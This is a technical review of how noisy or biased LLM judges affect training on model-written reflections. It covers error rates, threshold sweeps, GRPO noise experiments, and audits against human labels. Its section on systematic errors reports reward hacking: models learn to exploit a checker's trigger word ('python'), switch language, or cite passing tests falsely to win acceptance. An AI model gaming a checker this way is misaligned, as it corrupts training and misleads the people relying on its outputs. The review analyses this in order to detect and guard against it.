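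*When to Rethink* (2026) tested different thresholds with a model that handles images and text. The model scored the reliability of its own answers, and the threshold determined whether it accepted an answer or thought again. A threshold of 0.5 gave the best accuracy on all five tests, though other values did almost as well. The threshold applied when the model was answering questions, so a wrong acceptance affected one answer but not later training.

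*WebSTAR* (2025) tested a judge's threshold on training data made up of individual steps by agents that operate a computer. The model o4-mini scored each step, and the researchers compared their usual threshold of 5 with thresholds of 2, 4, 6 and 8. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps each time, so a stricter threshold did not mean less data. The paper describes the results at 5 as competitive, which is weak support for that exact value. The design is still useful for reflections, because holding the amount of data constant separates the effect of the accepted texts' quality from the noise of a small training set.

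The most informative threshold sweep is in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026), which filters whole programming problems without a judge. For each problem, the model wrote 15 programs, and the researchers ran them on the same inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. They measured how scattered the programs were across the groups (the entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1) and kept problems with entropy above zero but below a threshold τ, so a lower τ is stricter. On the problems they kept, they trained the model to prefer the program that agreed most with the others.

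Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold τ from 1.0 (loosest) to 0.1 (strictest) on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The average score on four coding tests barely improved at 1.0, improved most at 0.3 and declined at stricter settings. Data quality kept rising as the threshold tightened. The share of training pairs that correctly preferred a working program to a faulty one grew from about 15% to over 60%, but the number of such pairs fell. They attribute the decline below 0.3 to the smaller and less varied training set.

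In the main experiment, setting τ to 0.3 discarded most of the data, but training on the remaining 6,372 pairs raised the model's average score from 61.6% to 63.3%. Training on unfiltered data with the same method lowered the score to 61.0%. The best threshold also depended on the model. Using a separate validation set, the researchers again chose 0.3 for CodeLlama but chose 0.55 for the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder.

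This sweep can't show how much of the decline came from having less data and how much from losing the hard problems. Entropy correlated at −0.71 with the share of programs that worked, so tightening τ removed the hard problems first. Repeating the sweep with the same number of pairs at every setting would help separate the two explanations.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether web text needs any filtering before a model trains on it. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters. The loosest kept 50.4% of the text and the strictest 2.1%. They trained models of various sizes on each version, often with many passes over the same text, and measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text.

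With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With enough training, though, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with four of the five. The best filter therefore depends on model size and training length, as well as on the text.

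Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order. Large enough models eventually benefited even from these, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about France still tends to contain "Paris". Larger samples needed more training before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that reaching this point would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest training runs. They still expect filtering to matter at current levels of compute.

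This result is a poor guide to training on reflections. Web text contains information that the model doesn't yet have, so the model can learn from every page. When a model trains on its own reflections, the gate may supply most of the direction of the update, so looser filtering can remove much of that direction.

The other reason is the type of error. Mohri and colleagues expect normal-looking text that states falsehoods to harm a model, such as many copies of a sentence naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. They found few such documents in a brief check of Common Crawl, where pages supporting the right answers to test questions outnumbered pages contradicting them by at least ten to one. Fluent falsehoods like the one about time zones may be much more common among reflections.

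## What wrong acceptances and wrong rejections do to learning

In filtered fine-tuning, wrong rejections mainly waste good reflections, while wrong acceptances weaken the update. This follows from the counts in the first section if the judge's chance of error depends only on whether a reflection is good. The experiments that tested this used programs and mathematical answers, which researchers can check exactly, so they are indirect evidence about reflections.

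### How errors shrink the update

Let q be the share of good reflections among those the model writes. The acceptance rate, TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q), rearranges to

α = FPR + J × q.

If the true-accept and false-accept rates stay the same as the model changes, then

∇α = J × ∇q.

Training on accepted reflections moves the model in the direction that raises α fastest. If J is positive, that direction therefore also raises the share of good reflections fastest, and the judge's errors make the step smaller without changing its direction. If J is zero, the expected update is zero, and if J is negative, the expected update lowers the share of good reflections. In the running example, where q is 30% and J is 0.6, the expected update per generated reflection is 0.126, compared with 0.21 for a perfect judge.

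Filtered fine-tuning averages over the accepted reflections only, so its expected update is

J × ∇q / (FPR + J × q).

Suppose a judge never accepts a bad reflection but wrongly rejects three-quarters of the good ones. FPR is then zero and J equals TPR, so TPR cancels out of the gradient and leaves ∇q / q, the same result as with a perfect judge. The only difference is that the team has to generate four times as many reflections to fill its training set.

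Wrong acceptances don't cancel out, and they do the most damage where good reflections are rare. If only 1% of the reflections on a prompt are good, a perfect judge multiplies ∇q by 100, but the running example's judge multiplies it by about 2. Hard prompts therefore lose nearly all the extra weight that averaging over accepted reflections would give them with a perfect judge.

These results also assume that the judge is equally accurate on every prompt. If J is 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones, the combined update favors changes that improve reflections on the easy prompts.

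### Two thresholds compared

In a full round of filtered fine-tuning, the model trains until its output matches the accepted reflections, which multiplies each reflection's probability by its chance of acceptance and divides it by α. Good reflections end up with a share of q × TPR / α and bad ones with (1 − q) × FPR / α. Dividing the first by the second gives

new odds of a good reflection = old odds × TPR / FPR.

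The running example's judge triples the odds (90% / 30%). Now suppose the team raises the threshold, and the same judge accepts 60% of good reflections and 5% of bad ones. For 1,000 reflections, of which 300 are good:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Good reflections accepted | 270 | 180 |
| Bad reflections accepted | 210 | 35 |
| Acceptance rate | 48% | 21.5% |
| Precision | 56% | 84% |
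| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Odds multiplier | 3 | 12 |

J is slightly higher at the looser threshold, while the odds multiplier is much higher at the stricter one. J is the right guide if the team makes a single pass and takes an equal-sized step for each accepted reflection, because it determines the expected movement per generated reflection. The odds multiplier matters more for many passes over a large accepted set. One full round at the stricter threshold raises the share of good reflections from 30% to 84%, while two full rounds at the looser one, with new reflections in the second, raise it to 79%.

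The stricter threshold also rejects 90 more good reflections. The loss is small if they repeat lessons in the other 180, but it could be large if they contain the only correct lessons about some kinds of task. The formulas count all good reflections equally, so they can't distinguish between these cases.

### Filtered fine-tuning with planted errors

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in filtered fine-tuning. Their model, a version of Qwen3-4B, solved 20.4% of held-out programming problems. It wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 other problems, and the researchers used hidden tests to find which programs worked. They then built training sets with the same number of programs but different errors.

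Hiding three-quarters of the correct programs for every problem changed the trained model's accuracy by −0.03 percentage points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63). Admitting a quarter of false positives lowered it by 1.58 points. This agrees well with the cancellation above, but it depends on having enough correct programs left to fill the set.

They also varied precision directly, using 1,300 programs each time and repeating the training with 23 random seeds:

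| Share of programs that were correct | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision. The first-step formula also predicts a straight line, but its line reaches zero gain when precision falls to the model's own success rate, around 20%. The measured line reaches zero only when no program is correct, possibly because every model also trained on a fixed pool of correct solutions, which may have offset the effect of the wrong programs.

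Wrong programs could still do harm that didn't show up in average accuracy. In a related comparison, training on a set with no fully correct programs barely changed accuracy, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in eight tries fell by 3.16 points.

Quadrupling the number of candidates added 1.62 points with a precise gate, which required programs to pass every test, but had no clear effect with a more lenient one. A team with spare computing power would therefore do better to tighten the gate first, then generate more candidates to make up for the rejections.

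The same pattern appeared when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video games. A strict gate accepted only games that launched without errors, while a lenient one accepted 887 of 888 games, of which only 73 launched without errors. Training on 67 games from the strict gate raised the share of clean launches on new kinds of game from 8.8% to 13.6%. After training on 67 games from the lenient gate, 54 of them broken, the share was 8.6%.

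### What reinforcement learning does with the same errors

GRPO also pushes the model away from rejected texts, so a wrong rejection wastes a good text and trains the model against it. Zhou and colleagues compared wrong acceptances with wrong rejections under GRPO at the same J. Wrong rejections produced the larger gradient, and much of it pushed the model away from programs that had passed the tests.

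*Rate or Fate?* gives a mathematical model of this process. It groups a language model's possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring approaches, some good and some bad, and assumes random errors. GRPO then works like natural selection, with approaches that score above average gaining probability at the expense of the others. If p is the total probability of the bad approaches, the simplest version of the model is

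rate of change of p = −c × J × p² × (1 − p)² / √(α(1 − α)),

where c is a positive constant. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, bad answers gradually disappear, and a noisier checker only makes this take longer. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, bad answers take over.

GRPO divides the rewards by the standard deviation of the verdicts, which is the square root in the formula, so the speed of learning depends on both J and this standard deviation. In the running example, J divided by the standard deviation is 1.20 at the looser threshold and 1.34 at the stricter one. GRPO would therefore initially learn slightly faster at the stricter threshold, even though J is lower there.

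A KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point, changes the outcome of training as well as its speed. The share of bad answers settles between zero and its original level, and a lower J leaves more of them. A team that uses such a penalty can't count on longer training to make up for a weak judge.

The researchers tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with tests, then flipped some verdicts at random. They used no KL penalty and averaged each result over five runs. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

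| J | False-accept rate | Share of good programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change at J = 0 is clear. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large for a value so close to zero, and the paper suggests that overlong answers contributed, since any answer that reached the length limit scored zero. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning remains largely theoretical, because training stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisier runs were still behind.

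At a J of 0.3, wrong acceptances did more damage than wrong rejections. The paper links this to its long-run convergence rates, but those rates are better for the checker that makes only wrong acceptances, which did worse. The paper's formula for the speed of learning explains the result better. At a success rate of 12.8%, the checker that makes only wrong rejections accepts about 4% of programs, and the one that makes only wrong acceptances accepts about 74%. The first checker's verdicts vary less, so dividing by their standard deviation makes its early updates about 2.3 times as large as the second's.

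That figure assumes large groups. With the groups of eight used in the experiment, the first checker would accept nothing in 73% of groups, and its advantage would shrink to about 25%. The formula also predicts that the advantage reverses once the model succeeds more than half the time. Wrong acceptances may therefore have done more harm partly because the model was weak.

### How much random noise a model can tolerate

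In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. The score is the average share of unit tests passed, minus small penalties for answers without a code block. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem. The scores below are averages of two evaluations late in training, over three to six seeds.

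| Chance of reversal | J | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

A checker with the same J as the running example's judge lowered the score by less than a point, although the 95% interval for that difference runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points.

This kind of noise is unusually mild because it either preserves or reverses the whole ranking of the attempts. A judge that reads reflections one at a time is more likely to make separate mistakes within a group, which scramble the ranking. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual attempts 10% of the time, the best score was 0.864 (from only two runs), compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 without noise.

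They also trained models on a grid of 25 combinations of wrong-acceptance and wrong-rejection rates, each from 5% to 50%. At first sight, wrong acceptances look worse. The best score was 0.878 with 50% wrong acceptances and 5% wrong rejections, and 0.896 with the rates swapped.

But the grid can't support that conclusion, according to the paper. The researchers applied each kind of error to a whole group of attempts at once, so a false accept turned every failure in the group into a pass, and a false reject turned every pass into a failure. If only one occurred, all the attempts received the same score and the model learned nothing about which programs were better. If both occurred, the ranking reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probabilities of these outcomes, so any difference between swapped settings must come almost entirely from chance.

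Every setting in the grid used the same random seed, and scores for swapped settings differ by as much as 0.026. Smaller differences elsewhere in the grid therefore mean little.

Some of the apparent tolerance to noise may also reflect better formatting. An answer without a code block scored −0.25, and the researchers left this penalty intact when they added noise. Even at a 50% chance of reversal, the model could still learn to finish its answers and put the code in the right place. Its average peak score in that setting was 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. A reflection judge that reliably rejects incomplete texts could likewise make learning look more tolerant of noise than it is.

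### Which mistake costs more

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *The Illusion of Diversity*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and injected each kind of error separately, with three seeds per setting. The model's average accuracy over six tests was 48.4% without errors, 47.8% with 10% wrong rejections and 46.8% with 10% wrong acceptances. J is 0.9 in both noisy settings. The drop from wrong rejections is only slightly larger than the normal variation between runs, but wrong acceptances clearly lowered accuracy more.

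*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, also concludes that wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections at equal J, but it treats wrong rejections as harmful too. In one study it covers, correcting the wrong rejections of a rule-based mathematics checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

The review lists the choice between prioritising precision and prioritising J as an open question, and cites Plesner and colleagues in support of precision. In the current version of their paper, however, they write that their grid can't establish such a preference. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in training method. Filtered fine-tuning with plenty of candidates ignores rejected texts, so precision matters most, while wrong rejections also harm reinforcement learning.

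A judge with low precision can still be useful if its verdicts aren't used as a strict gate. The review describes a study in which models voted on the right answer and a checker influenced the weight of each vote. The checker's precision was only 25% to 39%, yet training on the weighted votes gave better results than training on ordinary majority votes in all 15 comparisons. Using the same checker as a hard filter made the results worse.

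### Errors that follow a pattern

Real judges make systematic errors rather than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the text, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to produce or avoid that property, but it can't learn to trigger a random error.

In that case, TPR and FPR change as the model changes, and the gradient has two more terms:

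∇α = J × ∇q + q × ∇TPR + (1 − q) × ∇FPR.

The last term moves the model towards bad reflections that the judge is more likely to accept. It can raise the acceptance rate without making any reflection more accurate.

Suppose that 1% of a model's reflections are false but cite passing tests, and the judge accepts all of them. It accepts 29% of other bad reflections and, as before, 90% of good ones, so its overall false-accept rate is still 30% and its J is still 0.6. If the team repeats full rounds of filtered fine-tuning with new reflections each time, the share of good reflections rises to about 94% after five or six rounds. But the judge accepts false reflections that cite passing tests more often than good ones, so they become more common relative to good ones every round and are in the majority after 33 rounds.

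If the judge accepted these false reflections only half the time, they would instead become less common relative to the good ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar result from controlled experiments on arithmetic tasks. When a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised an answer's chance of acceptance and how often the model initially used it.

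*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which reports these experiments, concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicts such outcomes. The researchers specified the errors by hand, but a real judge may have several weaknesses that interact.

Some systematic errors do much less harm. In another study covered by the review, faulty tests accepted some wrong programs and inflated the training scores, but accuracy on new problems didn't fall, and the wrong acceptances didn't become more common over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys based on a model's own mistakes did more harm, lowering average accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

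Systematic rejections can also shape behaviour. A model trained with a checker that rejected answers in English learned to answer in Chinese. A reflection judge that marked down admissions of uncertainty might teach a model to sound certain, even if the judge never accepted a false reflection.

Even random errors can affect learning in ways the theory doesn't predict. The review reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so tolerance for noise may be less common across models than it seems.

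A single measurement of J can easily miss a dangerous pattern. In the earlier example, a sample of 100 reflections would contain about one false reflection that cites tests. The team would be more likely to find the pattern if it collected a few hundred wrongly accepted reflections, looked for shared features, and repeated the check as the model changed.

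## How reliable and well calibrated LLM judges are

LLM judges make different kinds of errors depending on what they judge and how a system uses their verdicts. Few researchers have compared judges' verdicts on reflections with human labels, so most of the audits in this section cover answers or agents' replies.

### Ranking, calibration and consistency

A judge ranks well if it usually gives good reflections higher scores than bad ones. It is well calibrated if about 80% of the reflections it scores 0.8 are good, and likewise for other scores. It is consistent if it gives the same reflection the same verdict each time. A judge can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a judge that accepts everything is perfectly consistent but can't rank at all.

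The table shows a hypothetical judge that ranks reflections well in three kinds of work. Each cell gives the share of good reflections among those that received a given score.

| Judge's score | Coding | Research questions | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Higher scores mean better reflections in every column, but a reflection that scores 0.8 has a 90% chance of being good if it is about coding and only a 40% chance if it is about customer service. If each score is equally common, a cut-off of 0.8 gives a precision of 92.5% for coding, 77.5% for research questions and 50% for customer service. No cut-off would raise precision for customer service to 70%.

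The ranking also becomes unreliable when a team pools the three columns. A coding reflection that scores 0.6 is as likely to be good as a customer-service reflection that scores 0.9, but a single threshold of 0.8 would reject the first and accept the second. The team could set a separate threshold for each kind of work or convert the scores into probabilities, but either method would require human labels for each kind.

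Poor consistency is easier to fix, because averaging several scores removes much of the noise. Averaging wouldn't change the table above, though.

### Audits against human labels

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) audits an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Reviewers read whole test conversations, most with five to nine customer messages, and recorded the problems they found. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, and the system's automatic gate had caught two (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In another batch the gate passed all 100 conversations, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The title's "one in five" is a rough estimate over several batches.

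That figure describes the gate and is weak evidence about the judge, because the gate ignored the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or cart contents. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and none of its notes blocked a conversation.

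Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often noted real defects that had no effect on the gate, but in their own data many of its notes appear to be false alarms. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a total of 16 different conversations (20%). The judge reported a suspected bug in 57% of the conversations it read. If those 80 were typical, connecting the notes to the gate would have caught more defects but also rejected many sound conversations.

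As it stood, the gate's only errors were accepting conversations it should have rejected. A training set built with it would have contained every defective conversation. Teams should audit a judge's final accept or reject decisions as well as its comments, because auditing the comments alone could miss a fault like this.

Many of the missed problems were visible only across several messages. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's reply could look fine to a judge that didn't compare it with the cart. A judge also has to compare a claim about what fixed a program with several steps of the record.

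In other settings judges are too strict. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find unsafe replies by office assistants, such as a reply that tells one patient about another's treatment. It compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply written with access to memory and one without. The judge's recall, the share of unsafe replies that it flagged, was 0.99 with memory and 0.95 without. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that were unsafe, was 0.61 with memory and 0.69 without. When the judge assessed the narrower question of whether memory had caused a violation, its recall was 1.00 and its precision 0.50.

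Those low precision figures describe the replies that the judge flagged as unsafe, whereas a gate would keep the replies it did not flag. For replies written with memory, such a gate would accept 566 of 678 safe replies and 2 of 177 unsafe ones, so more than 99% of the accepted replies would be safe. The judge's main error would be rejecting safe replies that could have been used for training.

The same judge was much stricter in some domains than in others. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of safe replies in a simulated university registrar's office, 17% in a simulated medical practice and 1% in real emails from the energy company Enron. About half of its disagreements with the human labels came from flagging normal professional work. In another fifth, the judge cited information that the reply didn't contain. In one case, it reported a leak about a patient the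 reply never mentioned.

*LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited a judge with an easier job. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared answers about long conversations with reference answers, and three experts checked every verdict. On the LoCoMo question set, the judge made 294 errors in 3,768 verdicts, and 293 of them were right answers marked wrong. On LongMemEval, the same judge, using a different prompt, made 34 errors in 1,300 verdicts, marking 18 right answers wrong and 16 wrong answers right.

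The next table restates these audits as if each system had used the verdicts to choose training data. The LoCoMo and LongMemEval rates are approximate because they rely on rounded scores.

| What the system checked | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering conversations (batch of 100) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Office replies written with memory | 83% | 1% | 0.82 |
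| LoCoMo answers | 88% | 0.1% | 0.88 |
| LongMemEval answers | 98% | 5% | 0.93 |

The judge was more accurate on LongMemEval, but about 1.6% of the answers it accepted there were wrong, compared with one in about 2,200 on LoCoMo. The LoCoMo verdicts would therefore produce a cleaner training set for filtered fine-tuning when there are plenty of candidates. Reinforcement learning would also push a model away from the 293 right answers that the judge rejected.

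Error rates also depended on which system wrote the answer. On LoCoMo, the judge rejected about 6% of NanoMemory's right answers and about 20% of Mem0's. NanoMemory scored 68% and a plain search system 67% on the judge's raw verdicts, but after the experts' corrections the plain search system led by 74% to 72%. A judge could similarly favour one model's reflections over another's, or a later version of a model over an earlier one.

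### How well judges assess reflections

A reflection judge usually has no reference answer. It has to decide whether an explanation is right, and strong models often disagree about that.

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,821 recorded agent runs on six kinds of task, from text adventures to travel planning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the failures in each run, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the most important failures. The two models often classified a failure differently even when they agreed that it was important and roughly where it happened. Cohen's κ for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across the six tasks.

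The benchmark then tests whether a model can tell if a run went wrong, where, and why. Models were told where the failure was before they explained its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each explanation with the reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.75 and Qwen3-32B averaged 0.60, but on travel planning, where the failures were subtler, they averaged 0.29 and 0.13. When the models had to get all three steps right in sequence, each model succeeded on fewer than 30% of runs.

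The model that scores the explanations also helped write the reference answers, so it could favour explanations that resemble its own. Huang and colleagues report no human check of its scoring. Still, correct explanations predicted later behaviour. The researchers gave agents a recorded failure to learn from, then placed them in a situation where a similar failure could occur. For errors confined to a single step, agents avoided the similar failure 48.5% of the time if the underlying model had explained the recorded one correctly, and 37.3% of the time otherwise.

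A reflection that locates a failure correctly but explains it wrongly may be worse than one that doesn't locate it correctly. The model located the failure correctly in 745 cases, and in 363 of those it also explained it correctly. The published rates imply that agents avoided the failure in only about 21% of the other 382 cases, compared with about 40% when the model had not located it correctly. A judge that rewards specific detail could easily accept a reflection that has the right location but the wrong explanation.

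This evidence is indirect because the explanations answered the benchmark's questions, while the agents worked from their own memories. Some situations may also have been easier both to explain and to handle.

*AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports three checks on the reflections of an agent that manages a small share portfolio. Every few trading periods, a model wrote a reflection explaining the agent's recent results, which went into the agent's next prompt. The first two checks covered the 49 reflections from one run.

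- **Agreement with a rule.** Each reflection named the state of the market as rising, falling or flat. This matched a simple rule based on prices in 40 of 49 cases (82%), against about 39% expected by chance. Where the market was changing from one state to another, it matched in only 5 of 9. The model had market data such as sector returns in front of it, so this was not a hard test.
- **A judge's scores.** Claude Opus 4.7 read each reflection beside the actual results, with instructions to be sceptical. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave average scores of 3.9 for factual consistency, 3.6 for making a testable claim about causes and 3.4 for giving advice that the agent could act on.
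- **Shuffling.** The researchers replaced each reflection with one from a different period of the same run. Over five runs, the average Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with how much they fluctuate, fell from 2.13 to 1.54.

None of these checks shows that the judge's scores were right. The rule tested whether a reflection named the market correctly, which it could do while giving the wrong reason for a loss. Shuffling tested whether the reflections' content as a whole mattered, and that result is uncertain because the drop is only about one and a half standard errors across runs. To validate the judge, Xu and colleagues could have compared its scores with human ratings, or checked whether high-scoring reflections led to better trading than low-scoring ones.

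Researchers have checked similar judges against human ratings. The reflection judge that Minder and colleagues built agreed with human reviewers about 80% of the time. Yu and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B to score notes that a model had condensed from conversation messages, and three experts scored 100 of the notes without seeing the judge's scores. On a three-point scale, the judge matched the experts' majority score exactly for 91% of notes on faithfulness to the source and 85% on usefulness.

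That is encouraging, but condensing a message is easier to check than explaining a failure. The judge had the original message, the correct answer and the reasoning behind it. The agreement figures don't show whether the judge scored too high or too low, or how it would have compared with a judge that gave every note full marks.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

Many systems use the same model to write reflections and to judge them, so the judge may score its own text too highly. This bias is hard to measure, because when a strong model scores its own answers higher, they may actually be better.

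*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove that explanation by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equal one twice, with the order swapped. The researchers counted how often each model picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

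Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Self-preference therefore varies between models and isn't a general property of LLM judges.

One weakness of the measure is that it depends on two LLM judges to decide which answers are equal. When human experts grouped 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to tell apart, their groupings agreed with the automatic method's on 79.8% of pairs.

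The baseline also fails to remove the effect of a judge's style preferences, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will favour its own. In the baseline, either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so a preference for long answers doesn't raise the baseline average. The method therefore can't distinguish a judge that recognises its own text from one that prefers the style it writes in.

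The cause of a judge's preference for its own model's writing may not matter much for a gate. If all the reflections come from that model and the judge adds the same bonus to each, the bonus acts like a lower threshold, and raising the threshold would cancel it. A mistake shared by the writer and the judge is more dangerous. A model that wrongly attributed the missing sales to time zones might accept the same explanation when judging. A test that compares answers of equal quality wouldn't reveal this, and a different judge would help only if it made different mistakes.

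Asking more specific questions reduced the bias. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average among the strongly biased models when they picked a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those picks decided the result.

### Reasoning and newer models

These studies offer little support for the idea that a judge does better if it reasons before giving a verdict. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-235B picked the same answer in both orders on about 83% of pairs, compared with about 70% for the version that reasons first. The share was about 74% for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and about 21% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These are rough estimates, calculated by doubling each model's baseline.

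These pairs were close to ties, so a reversed choice isn't necessarily a mistake. The prompt also asked for a single letter, which may not have suited reasoning models. The Qwen models' self-preference was similar, at 0.09 without reasoning and 0.12 with it. But the 0.12 is doubtful, since the Qwen model with reasoning scored between 0.34 and 0.54 on all three main types of task.

Low consistency can also make a judge look fair. Llama-3.2-3B had almost no measured self-preference, but its choices depended almost entirely on position, and it picked the same answer in both orders only about 1% of the time.

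Reasoning can also make thresholds harder to set, because when a judge ends up almost certain of one score, it is hard to tell which verdicts were close. Reasoning cannot replace missing evidence, such as the record of the attempt.

Most of the judges in these audits are older than the strongest models of late 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Yu and colleagues used in July 2026, is among the newest judges to have had a large human check, and it was given reference answers. Newer models may well make fewer errors of judgement, but they would still fail in the ordering system because its gate never read the judge's scores.

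### Estimating the true share of good reflections

A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct the averages it reports. The first step is to label random samples of both accepted and rejected reflections. Labelling only the accepted ones would measure the judge's precision but not how many good reflections it rejected.

In the running example, the gate accepts 48% of reflections. If the team labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones, it should find about 56 good reflections in the first group and 6 in the second. It then weights each group by its share of the whole batch:

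- Good and accepted: 0.48 × 0.5625 = 0.27
- Good and rejected: 0.52 × 0.058 = 0.03
- Bad and accepted: 0.48 × 0.4375 = 0.21
- Bad and rejected: 0.52 × 0.942 = 0.49

The true-accept rate is 0.27 / 0.30 = 90%, and the false-accept rate is 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%. The weights matter most when a gate accepts nearly everything. Suppose it accepts 95% of reflections, and 90% of the accepted ones and 50% of the rejected ones are good. The true-accept rate is then 97%, but unweighted counts from equal samples of accepted and rejected reflections would give 64%.

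With these rates, the team can estimate the share of good reflections, q, in a later batch from the acceptance rate alone. Rearranging α = FPR + J × q gives

q = (α − FPR) / J.

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, introduced in medical screening in 1978. In the original batch it gives (0.48 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 30%. If the gate accepts 60% of a later batch, the estimate is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 50%.

The formula is correct only if the judge's error rates haven't changed. Suppose the share of good reflections is still 30%, but the bad ones have become more persuasive and the judge now accepts 45% of them. The acceptance rate rises to 58.5%, and the formula gives 47.5% good reflections even though the true share hasn't changed. In the LoCoMo audit, the judge rejected 6% of one system's right answers and 20% of another's, so this is a realistic problem. A team training its model needs new labels as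 the model changes.

### When the judge is too weak to correct

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the estimate. Suppose the team measures the error rates on 100 good and 100 bad reflections, then applies the formula to a new batch of 1,000 in which 30% are good. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the estimate.

| True-accept rate | False-accept rate | J | Margin (percentage points) |
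|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.6 | ±12 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.3 | ±25 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.1 | ±80 |

In the last row, the margin covers every possible answer. When J is zero, the acceptance rate carries no information about quality and the formula divides by zero.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the formula to estimate their ordering agent's defect rate from the share of items that the gate flagged. When the gate flagged nothing, the formula gave an estimate of zero or below, although people had found 23 defects. They also show that small errors in the inputs can change the estimate substantially. If a gate catches 20% of defects and flags 10% of all items, the true defect rate is 50% if the gate never raises a false alarm and 33% if it wrongly flags 5% of sound items.

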